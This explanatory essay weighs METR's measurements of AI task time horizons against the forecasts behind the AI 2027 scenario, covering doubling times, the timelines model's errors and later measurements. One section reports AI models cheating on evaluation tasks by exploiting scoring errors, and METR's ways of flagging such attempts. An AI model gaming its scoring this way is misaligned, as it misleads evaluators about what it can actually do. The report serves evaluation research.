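# Does METR's time-horizon trend support or undercut AI 2027's forecasts?

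## What did METR measure, and what did AI 2027 predict?

METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. In March 2025 its researchers proposed measuring AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task an AI should complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In April 2025 five forecasters and writers published AI 2027, a story with specific dates in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The numerical forecast behind the story drew on METR's measurements, so people now compare the two.

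The doubling time is the number of months it takes for the time horizon of the best models to double. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant, and superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. A single drop in the doubling time from seven months to four makes exponential growth faster, but growth becomes superexponential only if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

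### From human hours to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled about 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Most came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems that take people between one minute and about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research problems. The team also wrote 66 tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds, because early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail at everything longer than a minute and would otherwise have had no score to plot.

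METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks while it recorded their screens, and its own staff did the very short ones. The study used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length, or human baseline, is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, except for 21 tasks whose lengths the researchers had to estimate. Leaving out the failures probably makes the long tasks look shorter than they are, since often fewer than half of the people who tried one finished it. When the researchers applied the same method to the humans, they got a time horizon of only about an hour and a half, which they attributed largely to a pay scheme that rewarded giving up early.

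AI agents then try the same tasks, about eight times each. An agent here is a language model plus a simple program that lets it run code and shell commands. Each run counts as a success or a failure, with the bar set at human performance. Finally, for each model, the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

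p(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half.

A small example shows how the curve behaves. Take a model with a 60-minute horizon and β equal to 1, which is close to the value that the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the March study, imply. With natural logarithms the formula then shrinks to h / (h + t). Applied to five of METR's tasks, it gives:

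| Task | Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds | 99.9% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 98% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 87% |
| Write a script that converts data between formats | 56 minutes | 52% |
| Speed up a trading backtest with custom graphics-chip code | 8 hours | 11% |

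The 80% horizon of this model is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a plain-language summary of the study, reports roughly this pattern in the models of early 2025, which almost always succeeded at tasks under four minutes but less than a tenth of the time at tasks over about four hours.

The logistic curve assumes that every tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty, which is only partly true. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed most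 of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the rapid growth in those years may come from using human time to measure difficulty.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current figures, explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the AI works alone for two hours. Many small jobs also don't add up to one long one, so a thousand separate one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

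The 50% also needs unpacking. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. And the humans in question were outsiders to the work. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who needs much longer than someone who knows the project. (How far these tidy test tasks resemble real work is a larger dispute, for later.)

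The headline doubling time in METR's original plot was seven months, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports it as four. The article also relays MIT Technology Review's remark that people often misinterpret the plot.

### The March 2025 result

To find that figure, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was around 50 minutes in the paper's abstract and 59 minutes in its main text, and its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR figures from that month of about 55 minutes for the 50% horizon and 20 minutes for the 80% horizon. These differences hardly matter for the trend, since the gap between 50 and 59 minutes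 equals less than two months of growth.

The line gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days. METR was right to trust this slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unlucky choice of tasks raises or lowers all the horizons together without changing the slope. Even a tenfold error in every horizon would move the predicted date of a given capability by only about two years, because ten is a little over three doublings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human times to allow for failed attempts and thin data. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, that could change the doubling time too, but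 this possible bias remains untested.

There were already signs that progress was speeding up. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were both above the long-run trend line, and models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months. METR thought this was hard to distinguish from noise, since the faster trend for 2024–2025 rested on six models. It also suggested a possible cause. Companies had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long sequences of actions, which could keep speeding up progress or could be a one-time gain. The revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) added OpenAI's o3, with a time horizon of 110 minutes. o3 was far enough above the line that chance was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.006), though the doubling time for the whole period barely changed, at 207 days.

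The forecast depends heavily on which of the two rates one extends. METR asked when AI would reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, which is about 7.4 doublings from one hour. At seven months each, those doublings would take a little over four years and end in mid-2029; at three and a half months each, they would end in spring 2027. The March paper's simulations, which start from the fitted line rather than the best model, put the date between late 2028 and early 2031 with 80% confidence. On the 2024–2025 trend, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028. So even before AI 2027 was published, its dates looked early on one of METR's trends and possible on the other.

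### Why an exponential curve?

Kwa and colleagues also tried a linear curve and a hyperbolic one, which grows superexponentially and goes to infinity at a finite date. Both fitted the 2019–2025 data badly, while the exponential fitted very well, with an R² of at least 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit).

METR also considered a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows, but set it aside because eleven frontier models were too few to support the extra parameters. It could not have fitted worse than the ordinary exponential, which is a special case of it, and when the acceleration is slight the two curves are almost the same. The March 2025 data therefore count against a hyperbola running through all six years, but they are very weak evidence for or against a gentle acceleration that had only just begun.

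The same paper also gives a reason to expect superexponential growth eventually. An AI that could do every task human experts can, however long, at the required success rate would have an infinite time horizon. A growth curve can reach infinity by a finite date only if its doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 35 months. Kwa and colleagues presented their exponential as a description of past progress, not as a law. They thought it likely that AI would do a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and that this would bring a one-month horizon sooner.

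### The AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027 came out on April 3, 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who had written a fairly successful AI forecast in 2021. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, a top-ranked competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had worked on AI safety; and Romeo Dean, who was studying computer science at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. As the host of AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) points out, the work consists of a story and separate numerical forecasts in the supplements. The timelines supplement uses METR's data.

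The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that aims its AIs at AI research so that each generation helps to build the next. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, attach dates and quantities to the steps:

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | With Agent-1, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace; it is almost as good as top human experts at designing and running experiments |
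| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, and the pace reaches four times normal |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is a superhuman AI researcher |
| December 2027 | In one of the story's two endings, a collective of Agent-5 copies is already at work |

A superhuman coder is an AI that does any coding task its company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. In the story, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Algorithms still improve only four times as fast, because experiments take time and extra coding brings diminishing returns. A superhuman AI researcher removes more of that bottleneck. A company would rather rely on such systems alone than on its best human researchers without AI. The last two dates in the table appear in the chapter headings of BMann Consulting's repost of *AI 2027*, and *AI 2027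 vs. Reality* has artificial superintelligence arriving by that same December. From October 2027, the story splits into a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending.

### The most likely year and the median

AI 2027 did not confidently predict a superhuman coder by March 2027. In November 2025, the authors added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 was their modal year (the single most likely one) and that their medians (the dates by which they saw a 50% chance that the event would have happened) were somewhat later.

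The most likely year and the median year can differ when a forecast has a long tail. In a made-up example, a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years and the chance that it never arrives. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

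The gap between the scenario's date and its authors' own medians varied by author. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence had moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025. Lifland's was 2031, and his median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that the team kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, and because "it would be annoying to change." He suggested reading it as "an 80th percentile fast scenario." Critics can fairly reply that people have reason to hold the scenario to 2027, since the year is in its title and its foreword calls it a "best guess" and names predictive accuracy as the goal.

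Because of this distinction, an uneventful 2027 would show that the story was wrong about that year but would be only weak evidence against the probability forecast. Alexander's phrase, taken literally, means a one-in-five chance that events move at least this fast. A skeptic might give the same events a one-in-fifty chance. If 2027 passes without them, the evidence favors the skeptic by only about 1.2 to 1, because the skeptic gave that outcome 98% and Alexander gave it 80%. If they do happen, the evidence favors Alexander by 10 to 1.

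Better tests have to use the pace of progress along the way. In the forecasters' own assessment, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), progress has run at about 70–90% of the speed in the scenario. If nothing else changed, that would push the superhuman coder from March 2027 to between late spring 2027 and January 2028. The time horizon is a check that does not depend on the forecasters' judgment. METR has kept measuring it, most recently in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Whether a given doubling time supports or undercuts the forecast depends on how much growth the forecast requires.

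## How does AI 2027's forecast depend on the growth of time horizons?

AI 2027's dates require time horizons to grow much faster than METR had measured. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supplement that backs up those dates, started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and estimated when AI would reach the horizon of a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland put that horizon at 10 years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic, then a part-time intern at METR, put it at a month and a half. Reaching Lifland's figure from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings, and reaching Jurkovic's takes about 10. The story allows 24 months, from March 2025 to March 2027, so the doubling time would have to average 1.5 months for Lifland's figure and 2.4 months for Jurkovic's. METR had measured a doubling time of seven months over the long run and about three and a half months since 2024.

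Extending METR's trend at a constant growth rate therefore can't produce AI 2027's scenario. Even if the 80% time horizon doubled every three and a half months, it would be only about 29 hours in March 2027, so the forecast has to assume that growth speeds up.

### The inputs

Lifland and Jurkovic ran thousands of simulations, each with values drawn at random from ranges they chose. They measured time in working hours, so a week is 40 hours and a year is 2,000. The ranges in the table are 80% intervals.

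| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Doubling time at the start | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that the doubling time stays constant | 45% | 50% |
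| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |

AI 2027's forecast then adds about four months for making the AI 30 times faster and cheaper, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release.

The 4.5-month doubling time is a judgment that falls between METR's long-run and recent rates, with some weight on the 2.5-month doubling time METR had found on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bug reports. The required horizon is even more of a guess. Lifland thought that an AI could automate large coding projects if it could reliably do tasks that take the best engineers six months. He raised six months to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its human testers were slower than engineers who already know the code. On problems from METR's own code, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's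 staff. Jurkovic reasoned from the human testers' own horizon of only about 90 minutes, which suggested that an AI with a one-month horizon might already do much of the work of AI research.

### Two reasons for growth to speed up

The forecast contains two separate sources of superexponential growth. First, increasing the time horizon from one month to two may take less AI progress than increasing it from one hour to two, so steady progress would yield faster and faster doublings. Second, AI speeds up AI research, which produces more progress per calendar month. The probabilities in the table concern only the first source. The second applied in every simulation, so even the case that the supplement labels "exponential" was superexponential in calendar time.

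The first source is easy to work out by hand. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months.

The last column below is calculated from March 2025 with T = 4.5, r = 0.9 and no other adjustments. The other two columns use a constant doubling time.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Constant 7 months | Constant 4.5 months | 4.5 months, shrinking by 10% |
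|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | early 2031 | late 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | late 2034 | spring 2031 | spring 2028 |

However many doublings there are, the shrinking doubling times never add up to more than 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around December 2028. The choice of threshold, the most uncertain input, therefore matters much less. Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds are reached more than two years apart if the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, but only about eight months apart if it shrinks. On the shrinking curve, the horizon passes even 1,200 years by August 2028. The starting doubling time matters far more than the threshold, because each extra month in it delays the infinite horizon by ten months. Across the forecast's range of 2.5 to 9 months, that date runs from April 2027 to September 2032.

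All the dates in the table are later than March 2027. On the shrinking curve, the horizon in that month is about 38 hours, roughly a working week. The rest of the acceleration had to come from AI speeding up research. Lifland assumed that AI made algorithms improve about 1.1 times as fast in 2025, rising to 8.5 times by the arrival of a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's final figure was 5.5. Both attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so at Lifland's 8.5, overall progress would be a little under five times as fast.

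AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later model by the group behind AI 2027, reran the earlier one with Lifland's median inputs. The superhuman coder arrived in January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the last, and in September 2028 if doubling times stayed constant. The hand calculation gives spring 2028 and spring 2031 for the same two cases. The research speed-up and the smaller adjustments together therefore moved the first date more than a year earlier and the second about two and a half years earlier.

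### The curve in the story itself

AI 2027's story shows a steeper curve than its supplement. In a box beside the March 2027 chapter, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that if the trend kept speeding up, AIs could by then succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years. They described each doubling on the accompanying graph as 15% easier than the last, compared with 10% in the supplement's model. The claim requires a rate of about 15%. If the first doubling takes four months, the box's figure for the trend since 2024, and each later one takes 15% less time, the horizon grows from 15 minutes to two work years in 24 months. It becomes infinite around June 2027.

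*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) disclosed that the graph showed a different curve, because its code had applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm, a much bigger step than a doubling of the horizon. The curve was also a simplified illustration rather than a run of the timelines model, because Lifland had run out of time to make a proper one. It rose unusually fast in 2025 compared with the model runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, but arrived at a similar level by the start of 2027. AI Futures Project replaced the graph in December 2025. Comparing new METR results with the original graph therefore tests an illustration that set a higher bar for 2025 than the forecast did.

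### Why would longer tasks get relatively easier?

METR's argument from infinite horizons doesn't show when growth becomes superexponential, or how sharply. Lifland and Jurkovic were wary of the argument at first, noting that if success rates keep falling on longer tasks, as they did for METR's human testers, the horizon may become huge without ever being infinite.

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* also argues that going from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks should take fewer new skills than going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks, although both steps multiply task length by roughly 100,000. People handle a twenty-year project by breaking it into stages, noticing what has gone wrong and revising the plan. According to the post, someone who can do this for a year can mostly do it for ten, while going from seconds to a day requires many new abilities.

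Support has also come from outside the team. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that AIs are already well into the superexponential range on software work that is easy to check, because an AI that keeps finding and fixing its own mistakes can continue almost indefinitely. This mechanism is plausible, but it depends on easy and reliable checking, and much of AI research can't be checked easily or reliably.

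Later doublings of the time horizon could take longer if each new horizon requires a lot of training on tasks of that length. Today's AIs learn from enormous numbers of examples. A company can have a model predict the next word billions of times, but *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that it can't have one play a billion ten-hour video games. This is a serious argument for slower growth, and the forecasters themselves supplied most of it. Lifland and Jurkovic gave this possibility 10%, which looks low given how clearly they had described the mechanism.

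Lifland later tried to estimate the rate from his own coding experience by judging how much harder some increases in time horizon are than others, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. His comparison of the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less progress than the last. His comparison of one to four weeks with one to four years implied 30%. He concluded that the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones, and he expected substantial acceleration to begin at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. If he is right, doubling times could stay nearly constant while horizons are measured in hours and the superexponential forecast could still be correct, which makes the forecast more reasonable and also harder to refute.

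### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist who writes online as titotal published the most detailed critique of the model. AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding errors in the model and replied at length in late 2025.

One objection is that the date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and how quickly doubling times shrink, so it stays the same if the starting horizon is 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. AI Futures Project replied that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. If doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, a much weaker AI would also have a much longer current doubling time, and the whole curve would shift to the right. This is a good answer to the thought experiment, but it also implies that the forecast depends heavily on knowing where on the curve AI was in March 2025, which the forecasters had inferred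 from a handful of models.

titotal also showed that very different futures fit the same data. Two accelerating curves with three adjustable numbers each matched METR's points about equally well, yet one became infinite by 2030 while the other reached only a few months. AI Futures Project agreed, and said that this section of the critique would have been at home on its own blog. But the point is more damaging than that reply suggests. If the data can't choose between such curves, the 45% on this particular one rests on the conceptual arguments, and titotal considered those thin. AI Futures Project accepted that its reasoning had been underdeveloped, and it withdrew one argument, about the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it. It then said it should have given superexponential growth more than 45%. It also agreed that the speed-up since 2024 was not strong evidence, so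 the greater confidence came from further thought about the concept, with little help from measurement.

A third complaint was that the model, run backwards, did not reproduce the past. It implied, for instance, that AI had made research slower than no AI at all a few years earlier. Here titotal had found a real mistake. The code was meant to interpolate the extra speed that AI provides, the part of the multiplier above 1, but interpolated the whole multiplier instead. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the two methods give:

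- intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87 times normal speed
- in the code: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06 times normal speed

Correcting this moved the time-horizon method's median forecast later by nine months. The corrected superexponential curve also fits past horizons much better. AI Futures Project admits this was largely luck, since nobody had run the model backwards before publishing it.

### How far the dates moved

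The supplement also had a second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, to which Lifland gave significantly more weight. It estimates when AIs will match the best humans on METR's RE-Bench problems, then adds time for what those AIs would still lack. Lifland's central estimates, in months at the 2024 pace of progress, were 18 for longer horizons, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, 1.4 for handling several projects at once, 1.7 for specialized skills, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything overlooked. Time horizons account for about two-fifths of the total, so this method is less sensitive than the first to METR's trend. The other estimates are harder to check because they concern abilities that no benchmark yet measured. titotal argued that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, and AI Futures Project largely agreed and dropped it from the next model.

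In May 2025, after feedback from another reader, Peter Johnson, Lifland revised the time-horizon method, and its median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The median of the benchmarks-and-gaps method moved from December 2028 to March 2030. In the time-horizon method, 13 of the roughly 18 months came from properly accounting for diminishing returns to research. About five more came from letting superexponential growth begin at different horizons. Only a quarter of the simulations now had it from the start, and the chance of it beginning rose as horizons grew.

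The revised version still contained the coding error, which the authors disclosed in December 2025. After this and the other fixes, the median became November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Correcting errors and omissions in the model moved the time-horizon method's headline result more than two years later, without any new measurements. The largest single correction concerned how research responds to extra labor, which METR's plot does not bear on directly. With median inputs, the successor model of December 2025 put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old model's superexponential case. About two of those years came from a smaller research speed-up before the superhuman coder arrives, and only about 0.6 from slower growth in the measured 80% horizon.

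### In what sense did AI 2027 rely on METR?

The story's date did not come from METR's graph. Kokotajlo has said that he and his co-authors had formed their views and mostly finished writing before METR published it. He recalled feeling slightly relieved when he saw the graph, which moved him a little toward later dates. Lifland gave AXRP a similar account. He wrote the first draft in early 2024, when 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence. Kokotajlo's intuition was that AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks, and mainly needed training on long tasks. The timelines forecast came late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so it mainly explained the team's reasoning.

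*Beyond The Last Horizon* gives the opposite order of events. It says that the simulations peaked around 2027, as did other approaches, "so that was nice and convenient and we named the scenario 'AI 2027'." Kokotajlo and Lifland's order is more believable, since a full draft existed a year before METR's paper. It also makes the agreement between story and supplement weaker confirmation than it looks, because the people who chose the inputs already thought 2027 was likely, and those inputs allowed a wide range of answers.

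The authors also did not base their probabilities on the model alone. Lifland's median was 2030, later than either of his methods gave, because he expected factors outside the model to cause delays. According to a reply in *Comments on AI 2027*, each of the scenario's authors gave at least about a 20% chance of a superhuman coder by 2027.

AI 2027's story and its quantitative forecast rely on METR in different ways. METR's data supported the story after the fact, so a slower trend would have weakened the published case for 2027 without removing the intuition behind it. The quantitative forecast took its starting horizon and most of the evidence for its doubling time from METR, so new measurements affect it directly. The later model depends on the trend just as heavily. Kokotajlo called METR's trend the best single source of evidence but was "quite nervous about relying so much" on it, and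 in 2026 the group began to base its forecasts partly on coding uplift, the speed-up that programmers get from AI.

His own figures show how much the shape of the curve matters. With his inputs, the December 2025 model forecast an automated coder in 2029. This is the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Assuming a constant doubling time moved the forecast to 2034, or to 2030 if the doubling time stayed at the recent four months.

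## What have the measurements since March 2025 shown?

Since March 2025, time horizons have grown almost twice as fast as they did over METR's original six-year period. METR's latest estimate, from November 2026, is one doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate stayed constant, AI would reach AI 2027's two forecast thresholds in about March 2028 and early 2030. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, which would require growth to speed up. The measurements so far don't establish whether that is happening.

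The table gives 50% time horizons for four leading models, with confidence intervals in brackets. METR replaced its first task suite, Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. The two suites give different results for the same model, so comparisons between models make sense only within a column.

| Model | Date of METR's first result | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
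| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not measured | about 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) |

The figures for the first three models come from METR's announcement of the new suite. The Opus 4.6 figure, from Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), dates from March 2026, just after METR corrected its statistical mistake. In January, Cotra forecast that the best model would have a 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would be less than about 15 hours. By late February the best model had already reached half that 24-hour horizon, and Cotra, who now works at METR,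 called the forecast much too conservative.

### What Time Horizon 1.1 changed

The new suite has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing or the scoring contained errors or was easy for an AI to trick. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals for the best models. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated how long the rest would take.

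The new tasks also changed the measured rate of growth:

| Models included | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.0 | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 197 days (with old results for models before 2023) |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

The recent doubling times were about a fifth shorter on the new suite, although the AIs had not changed. Two early versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on it and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better overall but says it probably measures a slightly different trend.

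The choice of tasks therefore affects the doubling time more than errors in the human baselines do. ErnestScribbler's variants all changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but ErnestScribbler found much larger effects on the horizons themselves. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of growth at the current rate. The date when AI passed a given horizon is thus much less certain than the doubling time.

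### The suite ran out of hard tasks

A time horizon is easiest to estimate when a model fails at many of the longer tasks. Once it succeeds at most of them, where the fitted curve crosses 50% depends on a few failures on the longest tasks. For Opus 4.6, the interval from 5.3 to 66 hours covers 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of growth at the latest rate. For this reason, Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

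METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page of current figures on May 8, 2026, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The series also had more gaps than before, with no published horizons at that time for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says that it has limited capacity and that its list of results is not a complete record of the most capable models.

Cheating made the measurements even less certain. An AI cheats on a task when it gets a passing score without doing what the task asks, for example by exploiting an error in the scoring program. METR normally uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts, and then has several people review them. In June 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if attempts with cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.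 Another way of scoring them gave about 71 hours.

Those results imply average doubling times of 4.3 months, 2.4 months and less than 1.9 months since March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour. AI 2027's scenario requires an average of 2.4 months on Jurkovic's threshold and 1.5 months on Lifland's, although those figures are for 80% horizons. The same model can therefore be well behind the scenario or roughly in line with it, depending only on the scoring rule. The 11-hour figure is the safest to use because it gives no credit for work the model did not do. It may still be too low, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

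### TH2 and the dates it implies

Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite, TH2, in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, it adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some of the open-ended tasks call for judgment, and the outlet reports that models do worse on these. The doubling time on TH2 is 3.6 months, close to the 109 days that Time Horizon 1.0 gave for models from 2024 onward.

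From a 15-minute 80% horizon in March 2025, Jurkovic's threshold is about 10 doublings away and Lifland's is 16.3. At the new rate of 3.6 months per doubling, the trend would reach Jurkovic's threshold after 36 months, in March 2028, and Lifland's after almost 59 months, in early 2030. These dates are about 9 and 15 months earlier than they would be at a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the forecast's own starting rate.

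Neither date accounts for AI speeding up AI research. Even the easier threshold would be reached a year later than in the scenario, and the two dates show how much further progress would have to accelerate for the scenario to hold.

### Have 80% horizons kept up?

The calculation also assumes that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons. They did, very nearly, in METR's original study, and METR still calls the trends "very similar." For individual recent models, however, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon has risen. It was about 4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the original suite, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists 50% and 80% horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes for o3, a ratio of 4.6, and 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes for GPT-5, a ratio of 5.5. In early 2026 the leading model's 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon.

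In the logistic formula, the ratio between the two horizons is 4 raised to the power 1/β, where β is the steepness of the curve, so β is 1 when the ratio is 4 and about 0.6 when it is 10. If this change is real, AIs now sometimes succeed at much longer tasks, but the length of task they can do reliably has grown more slowly. The 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes to 70 in about 11 months, which is a doubling every five months. At that rate, AI would reach Jurkovic's threshold around May 2029 and Lifland's around the start of 2032.

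There is good statistical reason to doubt that the gap has widened this much. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's method, which fits a separate β for each AI, with a version that uses the same β for all of them. The shared β predicted success on held-out tasks better by 11 of 12 measures. With a shared β, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons never changes, so some of the apparent widening is probably noise. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is also less certain than its 80% horizon, because the suite has few tasks of that length. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the two horizons grow at the same rate over several years, but a forecast built on 80% horizons shouldn't rely on all the recent growth in 50% horizons.

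### How AI 2027's predictions have fared

In August 2025, a commenter replying to tdo said that AI 2027's original graph put the 80% horizon at about four hours at the end of the year. The commenter saw GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the superexponential model and doubted that any AI model would reach four hours by then. None did, but the four-hour figure came from the misdrawn curve rather than from the forecast itself.

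The forecasters compared the data with both curves in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that METR's 80% horizon had moved at 0.66 times the pace of the original graph and 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model. That run was chosen from those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027.

The second result is a success for the forecast, but 2025 was the easy part of the test, because a superexponential curve looks much like an ordinary exponential at first and most of its growth comes late. The same central run reaches an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three work weeks, by the end of 2026. A horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach only about 16 hours by then. Keeping up with the forecast through 2026 required far faster growth than METR's latest doubling time implies, so the measured horizon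 could match the forecast after nine months and be almost three doublings behind it a year later.

Across all the quantitative predictions, AI Futures Project put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The forecasters later raised this to 75%. These figures depend on how one combines very different predictions:

- On SWE-bench Verified, AI 2027 predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%.
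- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
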